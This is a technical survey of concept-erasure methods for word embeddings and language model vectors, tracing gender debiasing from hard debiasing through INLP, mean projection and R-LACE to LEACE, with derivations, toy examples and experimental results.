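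I don't think the objection shows that projection removes gender information. If a word's topic reveals its original gender leaning, that leaning is still recoverable. But the objection does weaken the claim that everything recoverable is bias.

### Would removing more directions be enough?

Ethayarajh and colleagues defended projection with a theorem. They start from the table $M$ of co-occurrence statistics that an embedding approximates, and call a word $w$ unbiased with respect to a set $S$ of word pairs if

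$$M_{w,x}=M_{w,y}\quad\text{for every pair }(x,y)\in S$$

For the pair "man" and "woman", this means that $w$ has the same association with both. If the embedding reproduces $M$ exactly, each entry is the dot product of $w$'s vector with a context vector, so the condition becomes $w\cdot(x_c-y_c)=0$, where $x_c$ and $y_c$ are the context vectors of $x$ and $y$. If every context vector is also the same multiple $\lambda$ of its word vector, the condition becomes $\lambda\,w\cdot(x-y)=0$, and projecting out all the differences $x-y$ satisfies it for every pair in $S$.

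Hard debiasing does not fully meet these conditions. Real embeddings reproduce $M$ only approximately. Bolukbasi and colleagues rescaled the vectors to length 1 before projecting, which the theorem does not allow, and they removed one principal component instead of the whole subspace spanned by the ten differences. The guarantee also covers only the pairs in $S$. Removing the direction "man" minus "woman" may not remove the difference between "policeman" and "policewoman", which may point elsewhere. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may be why words still cluster by gender after debiasing with a handful of pairs.

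A longer list of pairs would probably help, because a pair like "waiter" and "waitress" is likely to differ in several respects, and removing those differences would also remove some of the stereotype. But the theorem does not guarantee that the clusters would disappear. If every gendered pair in the toy vocabulary differed only along the first axis, removing that axis would make "nurse" unbiased with respect to all of them, yet its dot product with "receptionist" would still be 0.63. The definition constrains a word's relation to gendered pairs but not the relations among stereotyped words.

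*The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020) attributes the residual information to the way hard debiasing divides words into categories and, like Dev and Phillips, favours projecting every word. But the formula for the dot product of "nurse" and "receptionist" is the same with both methods.

Kenna (2021), in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, tested a method in which a second model predicts a word's projection on the he–she direction from its vector, and training penalises vectors that make the prediction accurate. The directions to remove are therefore not fixed in advance. With word2vec vectors trained on the text of *Metamorphosis*, clustering matched words' original gender leaning 99.4% of the time before debiasing, 88.9% after ordinary projection and 66% after adversarial training. The correlation with bias by neighbours was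 0.884, 0.693 and 0.431 respectively. The evidence is weak because the novella gives a vocabulary of only 1,312 words, but it suggests that the gender direction can be useful for labelling words even if deleting it is not enough.

Removing more gender information can also weaken legitimate associations. *OSCaR* (2020) describes an inference model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another. For two sentences linked by a legitimate gender association, the model gave only 16% probability to "entail" and 62% to "neutral" after projection.

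### Effects on programs that use the vectors

Gonen and Goldberg worried more about programs that learn from text than about analogies, which they called "party tricks". For example, a classifier trained on a biased set of résumés may learn to score words associated with men more highly, even without data on applicants' gender, and then do the same for similar words. They did not build such a classifier, so their experiments show that this bias is possible but do not measure any harm.

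In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) found that hard debiasing increased a classifier's gender bias. They trained a neural network to predict which of 28 occupations a person had from an online biography. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the share of people the network classified correctly, averaged over occupations. The gap was 0.091 with GloVe vectors and 0.119 with hard-debiased ones.

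The researchers' explanation, which has little to do with neighbours, is that hard debiasing makes the person's gender easier for the network to identify. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and their small gender components partly mask pronouns and other gendered words. Hard debiasing removes those components but keeps "she" and "his". When the researchers projected and equalized every word, including pronouns, the gap fell to 0.069 and accuracy stayed at about 82%. Projecting every word without equalizing gave a gap of 0.103, which was still worse than leaving the vectors unchanged. Even with every word projected and equalized, a classifier could predict the person's gender from the network's representation of the biography with 66% accuracy, against 86% for GloVe.

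Dawkins came closer to the résumé case with a coreference test that contains no explicitly gendered words. In "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful", "they" refers to the nurse, which fits a stereotype about women and looks. In "The nurse liked the doctor because they were beautiful", it refers to the doctor, which goes against the stereotype. With GloVe vectors, the system was right on 64.2% of the first kind and 46.8% of the second, a gap of 17.4 points. The gap was 14.3 points with hard debiasing and 18.3 with GN-GloVe. On the older test with "he" and "she", these methods had cut the gap from 29.0 points to 7.4 and 2.3 respectively. This roughly fits the idea that projection removes explicit gender but not implicit gender.

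However, the gap was not consistently smaller when gender was harder to recover. Kumar and colleagues' embedding, which pushes words away from neighbours they consider illicit, had the smallest gap, 10.2 points, although a linear probe still recovered gender from it with 95.3% accuracy. An embedding made by many successive projections had the largest gap, 22.4 points, even though a linear probe did little better than chance at recovering gender from it. The system also used unedited contextual vectors, which may have carried some of the bias. The results are also somewhat erratic, since swapping gendered words in the training text reduced GN-GloVe's gap to 2.4 points but raised that of the hard-debiased vectors to 27.0.

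WEAT scores are also poor predictors of bias in applications. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared them with measures of bias in several tasks and languages and found positive correlations only in very restricted settings.

### Models that compute vectors from context

The clustering test gives lower figures for models that compute vectors from context, even without debiasing. *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019) applied it to ELMo, an early model of this kind, and found an average match of 70.1% over ten runs, compared with 92.5% for hard-debiased word2vec. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because ELMo gives a word a different vector in every sentence, while word2vec gives it a single fixed vector.

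Probes trained with gender labels do better. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) trained linear classifiers on BERT, a widely used language model, at successive stages of its training. Gender became linearly separable by about the 20th pass through the data, and the information was spread over more than one coordinate. This rules out a single gender unit, but gender may still need only one direction, since a direction can have nonzero entries in every coordinate.

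Debiasing such models has had mixed results. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) ran the clustering test on stereotyped professions and found that most earlier methods did no better than the original embeddings. Its own two methods scored 59.7% and 57.4% (chance is 50%).

Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, looked mainly at model output. One of the five methods they tested, SentenceDebias, extends hard debiasing to whole sentences. It estimates a gender subspace from pairs of sentences that differ only in a gendered word, then projects it out. They scored the models on StereoSet, which measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped completion to one that goes against the stereotype. The ideal score is 50%.

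SentenceDebias barely changed BERT's score, from 60.3% to 59.4%. It lowered GPT-2's score from 62.7% to 56.1%, but more than doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, from 30.2 to 65.5. Meade and colleagues point out that a model choosing at random would score a perfect 50%, so GPT-2's score may have improved partly because it became a worse language model.

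Self-Debias was the most consistent method in Meade and colleagues' survey. It prompts the model to produce biased text, identifies which words become likely, and lowers their probability in the real output. This changes the output but leaves the vectors, and any gender information in them, untouched. Meade and colleagues also stress that the benchmarks can show that a model is biased but not that it is unbiased.

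Projection had almost no effect on how well the models learned other language tasks. After SentenceDebias, BERT's average score on a standard set of tasks went from 77.7 to 77.8, and GPT-2's went from 73.0 to 72.6. Meade and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the extra training for each task lets a model relearn any useful information the projection removed.

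## Iterative nullspace projection (2020)

The 2019 results suggest that hand-picked directions miss much of what reveals a word's gender. In *Null It Out* (2020), Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, including Gonen and Goldberg, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which uses a classifier to choose the directions. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, removes the direction the classifier relied on, and repeats both steps until no new linear classifier can beat guessing.

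### One round at a time

INLP takes a set of vectors, each with a label such as "male" or "female", and trains a linear classifier with weights $w$ to predict the labels. The classifier's nullspace is the set of vectors whose score $w\cdot x$ is zero. INLP moves each vector into the nullspace by rescaling $w$ to length 1 and projecting out that direction. The classifier then gives every vector the same score, so it can no longer tell the labels apart.

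One round is rarely enough, because several directions can predict the same label. Suppose the first classifier for the toy words has weights $(1,0,0)$. Projection sets the first coordinate to zero and leaves "nurse" at $(0,\,0.8,\,0.1)$ and "captain" at $(0,\,-0.8,\,0.1)$. A second classifier with weights $(0,1,0)$ still classifies all four words correctly, so INLP removes that axis too. "Nurse" and "captain" are then both $(0,\,0,\,0.1)$, which erases every difference between them, not only gender. "Receptionist" and "boss" are both $(0,\,0,\,-0.1)$. Each remaining vector belongs to one female-leaning and one male-leaning word, so a third classifier can do no better than chance, and the procedure stops.

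### Why the rounds add up to one projection

INLP's successive projections combine into a single projection because each new weight vector is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. This is not usually true of two projections in a row, such as Schmidt's.

The reason lies in how a linear classifier learns. If training starts with all weights at zero and uses one of the standard convex losses, each step adds a multiple of some training vector to the weights. In the second round, no training vector has a component along $w_1$, so no sum of them has one either, and $w_2\cdot w_1=0$. Write $I$ for the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged and $ww^\top$ for the matrix that picks out its component along $w$. The cross term in the product then vanishes:

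$$(I-w_2w_2^\top)(I-w_1w_1^\top)=I-w_1w_1^\top-w_2w_2^\top$$

This is the formula for projecting out the subspace spanned by $w_1$ and $w_2$. Applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, and the order of the rounds does not matter. Multiplying many such matrices lets rounding errors build up, so Ravfogel and colleagues recompute the projection in each round from all the directions found so far.

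They also proved that one projection shortens the distance between two vectors by at most the difference between their components along the removed direction. Two words that lean equally towards one gender therefore stay exactly the same distance apart. But this limit applies to each round separately, so the possible loss of distance grows with the number of rounds.

### Learned and hand-picked directions

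For the main experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues took the 150,000 most common words in a GloVe embedding. They labelled the 7,500 words furthest towards "he" as male, the 7,500 furthest towards "she" as female, and another 7,500 with almost no gender component as neutral. They then ran INLP for 35 rounds and tested on held-out words.

A linear classifier distinguished male from female words with 100% accuracy before INLP and 49.3% afterwards, which is no better than chance. A neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. The researchers expected this, since INLP removes only the information that linear classifiers can use.

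They also reported that a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, the kind of probe Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than chance. But in *Shielded Representations*, Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023) trained an RBF probe after INLP on the same word lists and reached 94.4%. The setting $\gamma$, which controls how quickly similarity falls with distance, may explain the disagreement, because a kernel classifier with a badly chosen $\gamma$ can fail on vectors it could otherwise separate. Whatever the cause, the chance result is poor evidence that the information was gone.

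INLP might have outperformed earlier methods only because it removed more directions. To check this, Ravfogel and colleagues compared two ways of removing ten directions. After ten rounds of INLP, a linear classifier identified gender with 54.4% accuracy. When they instead removed the ten difference vectors within Bolukbasi and colleagues' gendered word pairs, accuracy was still 80.7%.

The learned directions do better because INLP uses "he" minus "she" only to label the words, then looks for any direction that predicts the label, including ones people wouldn't think of as gender. In the comparison with height and shoe size, INLP would also delete the shoe-size column. But the labels still come from the 2016 definition of bias, so a word whose bias this definition misses gets the wrong label or none.

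### The 2019 tests again

Ravfogel and colleagues repeated Gonen and Goldberg's tests on the new embedding. They grouped the 2,000 most female-leaning and 2,000 most male-leaning words into two k-means clusters and scored how well the clusters matched the genders, from 0% for no relation to 100% for a perfect match. The score fell from 100% to 0.31%. The associations between names and stereotyped words were no longer statistically significant, with p-values of 0.855 for career and family, 0.302 for art and mathematics, and 0.761 for art and science.

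Bias by neighbours mostly remained after the projection. Its correlation with the original bias, across Bolukbasi and colleagues' list of professions, fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Some of that correlation reflects topic, as with "chemist" and its scientific neighbours.

Clustering probably fails while a word's neighbours still indicate its gender association because the two tests work at different scales. K-means with two centres finds only the broadest division of the words. Projection may break that division but leave many small groups intact, such as nursing words and football words, with the female-leaning groups scattered among the male-leaning ones. Neither two clusters nor one flat boundary would then match gender, but a word's nearest neighbours would. A neural network could also learn the scattered groups, which fits its 85% accuracy.

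### Biographies

The researchers then applied INLP to the task that Prost and colleagues had used, predicting a person's profession from an online biography. They represented each of 393,423 biographies by a vector from BERT. They also measured the gender gap in accuracy, but combined the gaps for the 28 professions by taking their root mean square.

A classifier may be unable to predict gender across a whole set of biographies but still predict it among, say, the nurses. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained the gender classifier in each round on people from a single, randomly chosen profession. They ran 300 rounds, which could remove up to 300 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and then retrained the profession classifier on the projected vectors.

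INLP roughly halved the gender gap, from 0.184 to 0.095, but accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. The classifier had favoured women most in professions where women are common, and INLP reduced the correlation between the gap and women's share of a profession from 0.883 to 0.470. With the simplest representation, which records only the words in each biography, the gap fell from 0.203 to 0.124 and accuracy rose slightly, from 78.2% to 80.1%.

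### One projection instead of many

Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions encode gender. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, argued that the number of rounds depends more on the classifier than on how many directions encode gender. A support vector machine chooses its direction using only the words closest to the boundary between the two groups. Projecting out that direction makes the groups overlap near the boundary, but most of the words may remain easy to separate, so INLP needs another round.

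Their alternative, mean projection, uses every word. It subtracts the average male vector from the average female vector and projects out the difference, so the two groups have the same average. In the table, the INLP column gives results after 35 rounds, except in the linear classifier row.

| Test | Original GloVe | INLP | Mean projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, accuracy on gender | 100% | 50.5% after 14 rounds | 50.6% |
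| Small neural network, accuracy on gender | – | 85.0% | 81.6% |
| Correlation of original bias with bias by neighbours | 0.852 | 0.734 | 0.745 |
| Changed neighbours, 40 random words (of 120) | – | 43 | 8 |
| Changed neighbours, 22 first names (of 66) | – | 56 | 24 |
| Agreement with human similarity ratings (SimLex-999) | 0.373 | 0.489 | 0.385 |
| Name association, career and family (0 = none) | 0.738 | 0.008 | 0.173 |

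A single mean projection hid gender from the linear classifier as effectively as 14 rounds of INLP, and it disturbed far fewer words. After INLP, the neighbours of "Robert" changed from "Richard", "William" and "James" to words such as "Pattinson", and "Sophia" moved next to "Hagia". After mean projection, "Robert" kept all three original neighbours.

INLP's better agreement with human ratings in the last two rows comes mostly from reducing the number of dimensions. Ravfogel and colleagues had found the improvement puzzling, since a projection can only lose information. Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested whether it had anything to do with gender by removing random directions. Thirty-five random projections alone raised the SimLex score to 0.447 on average, and mean projection followed by 34 random ones gave 0.478.

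The results for name associations were similar. On average, random projections after mean projection lowered the career and family score to the level INLP reached. Random projections on the original vectors did not help, so the targeted first step was necessary. But the results did not show that the later rounds of INLP removed more gender.

On the biographies, mean projection used one direction for each of the 28 professions. In this rerun, the gap for BERT was 0.153 before any projection, 0.065 after INLP and 0.087 after mean projection, with about 75% accuracy for both methods. INLP's extra directions may have helped reduce the gap here.

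Mean projection also works on the toy words. The difference in means points along $(0.9,\,1.6,\,0)$, and projecting it out gives roughly these vectors:

| Word | he–she axis | stereotype axis | unrelated axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.1 |
| receptionist | −0.04 | 0.02 | −0.1 |
| captain | −0.04 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| boss | 0.04 | −0.02 | −0.1 |

The vectors for the female-leaning and male-leaning words now both average zero, and no flat boundary separates the two groups. But the product of the first and third coordinates is positive for the two female-leaning words and negative for the two male-leaning ones, so a nonlinear probe can still classify all four.

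*LEACE* (2023) later proved that linear guardedness holds exactly when every class has the same average vector. This guarantee concerns a classifier's expected loss, so a linear classifier can still get more than half the labels right. In the toy example, a flat boundary that cuts off "nurse" alone classifies three of the four words correctly. Haghighatkhah and colleagues showed that far more labels can be recovered when a few outliers pull an average away from most of its group. For some arrangements of 7,500 words per gender in 300 dimensions, some linear classifier makes at most 25 mistakes after any single projection. The GloVe vectors are evidently far from this worst case. For such cases, they proposed a version based on a type of median, which is nearly the best possible but takes a lot of computation.

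### Choosing the projection as a game

INLP never revises a direction once it has removed it. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) instead optimises the whole projection at once, in a method called R-LACE. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) writes the underlying problem as a game between a linear predictor $\theta$ and a projection $P$ that removes $k$ directions:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P}\ \sum_{n}\ell\big(y_n,\ \theta^\top P x_n\big)$$

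Here $y_n$ is the label of vector $x_n$, and the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong the prediction is. Training adjusts the predictor's parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss and the projection $P$ to raise it. This problem is hard to optimise because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. For example, averaging the projection that deletes the first coordinate with the one that deletes the second gives a matrix that halves both. R-LACE therefore allows these averages while it alternates between updating $\theta$ and $P$, then converts the result into a true projection that removes exactly $k$ directions.

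*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes INLP as a "hard sequential counterpart" of this game, since INLP alternates between fitting a predictor and removing the directions it uses. The practical difference is that R-LACE may need to remove only a few well-chosen directions. Iskander and colleagues compared both methods with their own nonlinear variant of INLP, which trains a small neural network in each round and moves every vector very close to the network's decision boundary.

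| Method | GloVe, linear probe | GloVe, RBF probe | BERT biographies, neural probe | BERT, profession accuracy | BERT, gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 79.9% | 0.156 |
| INLP | 55.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% | 75.7% | 0.135 |
| R-LACE | 53.8% | 92.5% | 98.6% | 79.8% | 0.135 |
| Nonlinear variant | 56.6% | 69.9% | 69.7% | 78.8% | 0.099 |

R-LACE narrowed the gender gap as much as INLP did, with almost no loss of accuracy. A nonlinear probe could still recover gender almost fully after either method. INLP's effect on the gap is much smaller here than in Ravfogel and colleagues' own experiment, perhaps because the two groups ran it differently. The nonlinear variant removed much more, but the correlation with bias by neighbours was still 0.598. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* uses the same approach with curved boundaries, but in Iskander and colleagues' test, an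 RBF probe still recovered gender with 96.2% accuracy afterward.

### Removal as a test of what a model uses

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds in its vectors. They removed a grammatical property from BERT's final vectors and measured how well BERT could still predict words. They took a drop in accuracy as evidence that BERT had relied on the property.

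Deleting hundreds of directions could harm any model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. In another control, they gave the model the correct value of the deleted property, retrained the output layer and checked whether accuracy recovered. The table gives results for sentences in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. Its accuracy on these was about 94% before any removal.

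| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal (majority guess) | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
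| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could easily find phrase boundaries, but removing them did no harm, so BERT does not seem to need them at that stage. Removing the 12 part-of-speech tags, however, lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions, and accuracy recovered fully when the model was given the tags again. When BERT had to guess hidden words, accuracy fell most on small grammatical words. It fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

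The evidence for grammatical relations is much weaker. INLP removed 738 of 768 dimensions, and removing random directions was nearly as destructive, so the experiment shows little about what BERT used. This is the clearest example of the problem with removing many directions, since hardly any of the vector is left to test.

Elazar and colleagues also removed the 12 tags at earlier layers and probed the layers above. When BERT could see the word, removing the tags at one of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points. The later layers had largely rebuilt the information from what the projection left. Removing the tags in the upper half of the network lowered accuracy by 17 to 46 points. The researchers cautioned that INLP removes only linear information, and that its classifiers may rely on features that merely correlate with the property.

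### When the classifier learns the wrong feature

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) studied that last risk in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They proved that a classifier can rely on unrelated features even when the concept's own features would give it 100% accuracy. A support vector machine looks for the boundary with the widest margin, which is the distance to the nearest examples. If another feature correlates with the label among those examples, giving it some weight widens the margin, so the learned direction tilts away from the concept.

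An invented example shows how projecting out gender can make a fair classifier unfair. Each person's vector has a profession feature that is positive for doctors and a gender feature that is positive for women. A fair profession classifier uses only the profession feature, so it treats a female doctor with the vector $(0.5,\,1)$ and a male doctor with the vector $(0.5,\,-1)$ alike. Suppose most doctors in the training data are women and the gender classifier learns the tilted direction $(0.6,\,0.8)$. Projecting it out turns the woman's vector into $(-0.16,\,0.12)$ and the man's into $(0.8,\,-0.6)$. The profession classifier now labels only the man as a doctor.

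Kumar, Tan and Sharma looked for this effect in four datasets. They first trained a task classifier on examples that all had the same value of the concept. The classifier could not learn to use the concept, so INLP should not have changed its accuracy. In one test, the task was to detect whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of words such as "nobody" and "never". Whenever the concept correlated with the task, INLP eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to that of random guessing. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%.

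Stopping INLP earlier did not solve the problem. In a synthetic dataset where the two labels agreed in 80% of cases, accuracy began to drop at about the seventh round. By then, changing the concept in the input moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, a larger shift than before INLP.

This is a serious objection to amnesic probing, which treats a drop in accuracy as a sign that the model uses the removed property. Removing random directions doesn't control for this, because they are no more likely to line up with a correlated feature than with any other. Restoring the property is a better control, and it supports the result for the 12 part-of-speech tags, although retraining the output layer may hide some of the damage.

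Mean projection has the same weakness because the difference in means includes every feature whose average differs between the groups. If most doctors in the data are women, the average profession feature differs by gender, and a linear classifier can still predict gender until the averages match. Any method that achieves linear guardedness on such data must therefore change the profession feature too.

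Ravfogel and colleagues trained each gender classifier within one profession, which should reduce the problem because knowing the profession no longer helps to predict gender. They used the same method in an experiment on tweets, where the task was to predict sentiment and the attribute to remove was the writer's race, inferred from dialect. When race and sentiment were uncorrelated, INLP barely changed accuracy (76% to 75%). When 80% of the positive tweets came from one group, INLP reduced the gap between the groups from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. The classifier probably reached 84% partly by using race as a shortcut. But 67% is also well below the 76% it reached without that shortcut, which suggests that INLP removed information about sentiment as well.

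## Closed-form linear erasure with LEACE (2023)

INLP and R-LACE both train classifiers to find the directions to remove, so they can stop only when a new classifier happens to fail. Belrose and colleagues, in *LEACE* (2023), showed that this search is unnecessary. Their method, least-squares concept erasure, computes a single edit from the averages and covariances of the vectors. After the edit, no linear predictor of the concept has a lower loss than a constant guess on the data used to compute it. Among all edits that multiply the vectors by a matrix and add a constant, this one changes the vectors the least while meeting that condition.

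### What linear guardedness requires

Let $X$ be a vector drawn at random from the data and $Z$ its label, one of $k$ classes. A linear predictor turns the vector into one score per class, $\eta(X)=b+AX$, where $b$ is a list of constants and $A$ a matrix of weights. A loss $L(\eta,z)$ measures how badly the scores fit the true label $z$. It is convex if averaging two sets of scores never gives a higher loss than the average of their two losses. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, and squared error are both convex. The error rate is not, because the error on each example jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary.

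A constant predictor outputs the same scores $c$ for every vector. The vectors linearly guard the labels if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(b+AX,\,Z)\big]\ \ge\ L_\tau,\qquad L_\tau=\inf_{c}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(c,Z)\big]$$

for every choice of $b$ and $A$ and every nonnegative convex loss $L$. For two equally common classes and cross-entropy, the best constant guess is fifty-fifty and $L_\tau$ is $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

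### Equal means

Belrose and colleagues proved that the labels are linearly guarded exactly when the average vector $\mu_i$ of each class $i$ equals the average $\mu$ of all vectors. This avoids having to check every predictor and every convex loss, which would be impossible.

To see that equal means are enough, take any linear predictor and split its expected loss by class:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(b+AX,Z)]=\sum_i P(Z=i)\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(b+AX,\,i)\,\big|\,Z=i\big]\ \ge\ \sum_i P(Z=i)\ L(b+A\mu_i,\ i)$$

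The inequality holds because the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average (Jensen's inequality). It means the predictor would do at least as well if every vector were replaced by its class's average. If the class averages all equal $\mu$, the right-hand side is the loss of a constant predictor that outputs $b+A\mu$, so that loss is at least $L_\tau$.

Conversely, suppose the vectors guard the labels. Then a constant predictor is optimal for cross-entropy in particular. Its probability for each class $i$ is the class's frequency $p_i$, and a small change in the weights $A$ cannot lower the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to the weights for class $i$ must therefore be zero:

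$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p_i-\mathbf{1}[Z=i])\,X\big]=p_i\,\mu-p_i\,\mu_i=0$$

Dividing by $p_i$ gives $\mu_i=\mu$.

A third form of the same condition is that no coordinate of the vectors covaries with the labels. If $Z_i$ is 1 for members of class $i$ and 0 otherwise, then $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z_i)=p_i(\mu_i-\mu)$, so these covariances are all zero exactly when the class averages are equal. Some earlier methods had therefore met the condition without a proof. Mean projection makes two class averages equal by construction. Spectral attribute removal (SAL), which projects out directions in which vectors and labels covary, does the same for any number of classes if it removes all of those directions.

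### Three words out of four

After mean projection, a linear classifier can still get three of the four toy words right, even though both classes have the same average. Each word's second coordinate is the same fixed multiple of its first, so it adds no information. After rescaling the first and third coordinates, "nurse" is $(1,1)$, "receptionist" $(-1,-1)$, "captain" $(-1,1)$ and "boss" $(1,-1)$.

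Suppose a classifier calls a word female if the linear score $x_1+x_3-1$ is positive. The scores are 1, −3, −1 and −1, so only "receptionist" is wrong. The three correct answers each have a margin of 1, and the wrong one has a margin of −3. Because the two classes have equal averages and equally many words, the margins sum to zero for every linear score. The large error therefore raises a convex loss at least as much as the three small successes lower it. Here the average cross-entropy is about 1.00, worse than the 0.69 of a coin flip, although the classifier gets 75% of the words right.

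Linear guardedness rules out a perfect linear classifier, because two groups on opposite sides of a flat boundary cannot have the same average. A nonlinear classifier can still sort all four words by the sign of $x_1x_3$.

### The smallest edit

Belrose and colleagues considered edits of the form $r(x)=Px+b$, where $P$ is a matrix. Covariance passes through $P$, so the edited vectors guard the labels exactly when

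$$P\,\Sigma_{XZ}=0$$

where $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is the matrix of covariances between the vectors' coordinates and the class labels. The edit has to send every column of $\Sigma_{XZ}$ to zero. With two classes the columns all point along the difference in means, which is also the direction that directional ablation removes from chat models. What $P$ does to the rest of the space is up to the researcher, and LEACE chooses it to make the average squared change $\mathbb{E}\|r(X)-X\|^2$ as small as possible.

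Suppose first that the vectors average to zero. The derivation starts by whitening them, which means multiplying them by $W=(\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2})^{+}$. Here $\Sigma_{XX}$ is the covariance matrix of the vectors, and the plus sign marks the pseudoinverse, a version of the inverse that also works when some directions have no variance. The whitened coordinates are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. One can then rotate the axes so that the first few coordinates contain all the covariance with the labels.

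Each coordinate of the original vector is a weighted sum of the whitened coordinates. Each coordinate of the edited vector is also such a sum, but with weights we can choose. Guardedness requires the weights on the first few whitened coordinates to be zero. Because the whitened coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the expected squared change is the sum of the squared differences between the old and new weights. Keeping all the other weights the same therefore minimizes this change.

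LEACE therefore whitens the vector, keeps only the part that covaries with the labels, converts that part back to the original coordinates and subtracts it. If the average is not zero, it subtracts the average first, so that the edit leaves the overall average where it was:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}\,\Pi\,W\,(x-\mu)$$

where $\Pi$ is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$, the whitened directions that covary with the labels. The argument treats each original coordinate separately, so the same formula stays optimal if some coordinates count more than others in the measure of change.

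### Why the projection is oblique

An orthogonal projection isn't the smallest edit, even though it moves each point to the nearest point of the target subspace. The condition $P\Sigma_{XZ}=0$ fixes what the edit deletes but not the subspace in which the edited vectors lie, and an orthogonal projection picks that subspace without regard to how the data vary.

With two classes and difference in means $\delta$, the formula simplifies to

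$$r(x)=x-\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma_{XX}^{+}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma_{XX}^{+}\,\delta}\ \delta$$

Orthogonal projection also subtracts a multiple of $\delta$, but it computes that multiple without $\Sigma_{XX}^{+}$. LEACE uses the other coordinates to estimate how much of a vector's position along $\delta$ is due to its class.

The paper gives an example with two coordinates. The first coordinate $X_1$ and the label $Z$ are independent, each 1 or −1 with equal chance, and the second coordinate is their sum, $X_2=X_1+Z$. Only $X_2$ covaries with the label, so the orthogonal edit sets it to zero, an average squared change of 2. But half the variance of $X_2$ comes from $X_1$. LEACE replaces $X_2$ with $X_1$, which removes exactly $Z$, an average squared change of 1. This edit is an oblique projection, meaning that applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, but it moves points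 in a direction that isn't perpendicular to the subspace where they end up.

For the toy words, LEACE reads the amount to subtract from the second coordinate alone, because that coordinate is 0.8 for both female-leaning words and −0.8 for both male-leaning ones. The edited vectors are

| Word | he–she axis | stereotype axis | unrelated axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 |
| receptionist | −0.05 | 0 | −0.1 |
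| captain | −0.05 | 0 | 0.1 |
| boss | 0.05 | 0 | −0.1 |

LEACE has subtracted exactly the class average from each word's vector. Here it changes the vectors only slightly less than orthogonal projection does (an average squared change of 0.8425 instead of 0.8431), and the product of the first and third coordinates still reveals the gender.

On real data the label is rarely so easy to read. Someone who knew the label of every vector could make a smaller edit than LEACE does by subtracting each vector's class average and adding the overall average. LEACE needs labels only to compute $\Sigma_{XZ}$, and the same edit then applies to unlabelled vectors.

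### Gender in BERT's vectors

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on the online biographies used in earlier experiments, with vectors from BERT's last layer. LEACE was the only method that reduced a linear probe for gender to chance accuracy with a small edit, and it removed only one direction. R-LACE came close to this result, unlike INLP. LEACE was also about 100 times faster because it needs no step-by-step training.

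A classifier that predicts people's professions scored 79.3% on the original vectors and 77.3% on the edited ones. The gender gap in its accuracy, combined over professions as in the INLP experiment, fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

When the researchers refitted the profession classifier on the edited vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of its earlier reduction. LEACE had disrupted the existing classifier's use of gender, but the refitted classifier seems to have found other information that led it to treat men and women differently. This is compatible with linear guardedness, which makes every linear score average the same over all men as over all women, whereas the gap compares men and women within one profession.

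### Part of speech, one layer at a time

The researchers also reran Elazar and colleagues' amnesic probing of BERT, using both LEACE and INLP. They used 18 part-of-speech tags and edited one layer per run. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and even after that a probe could identify the tags more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

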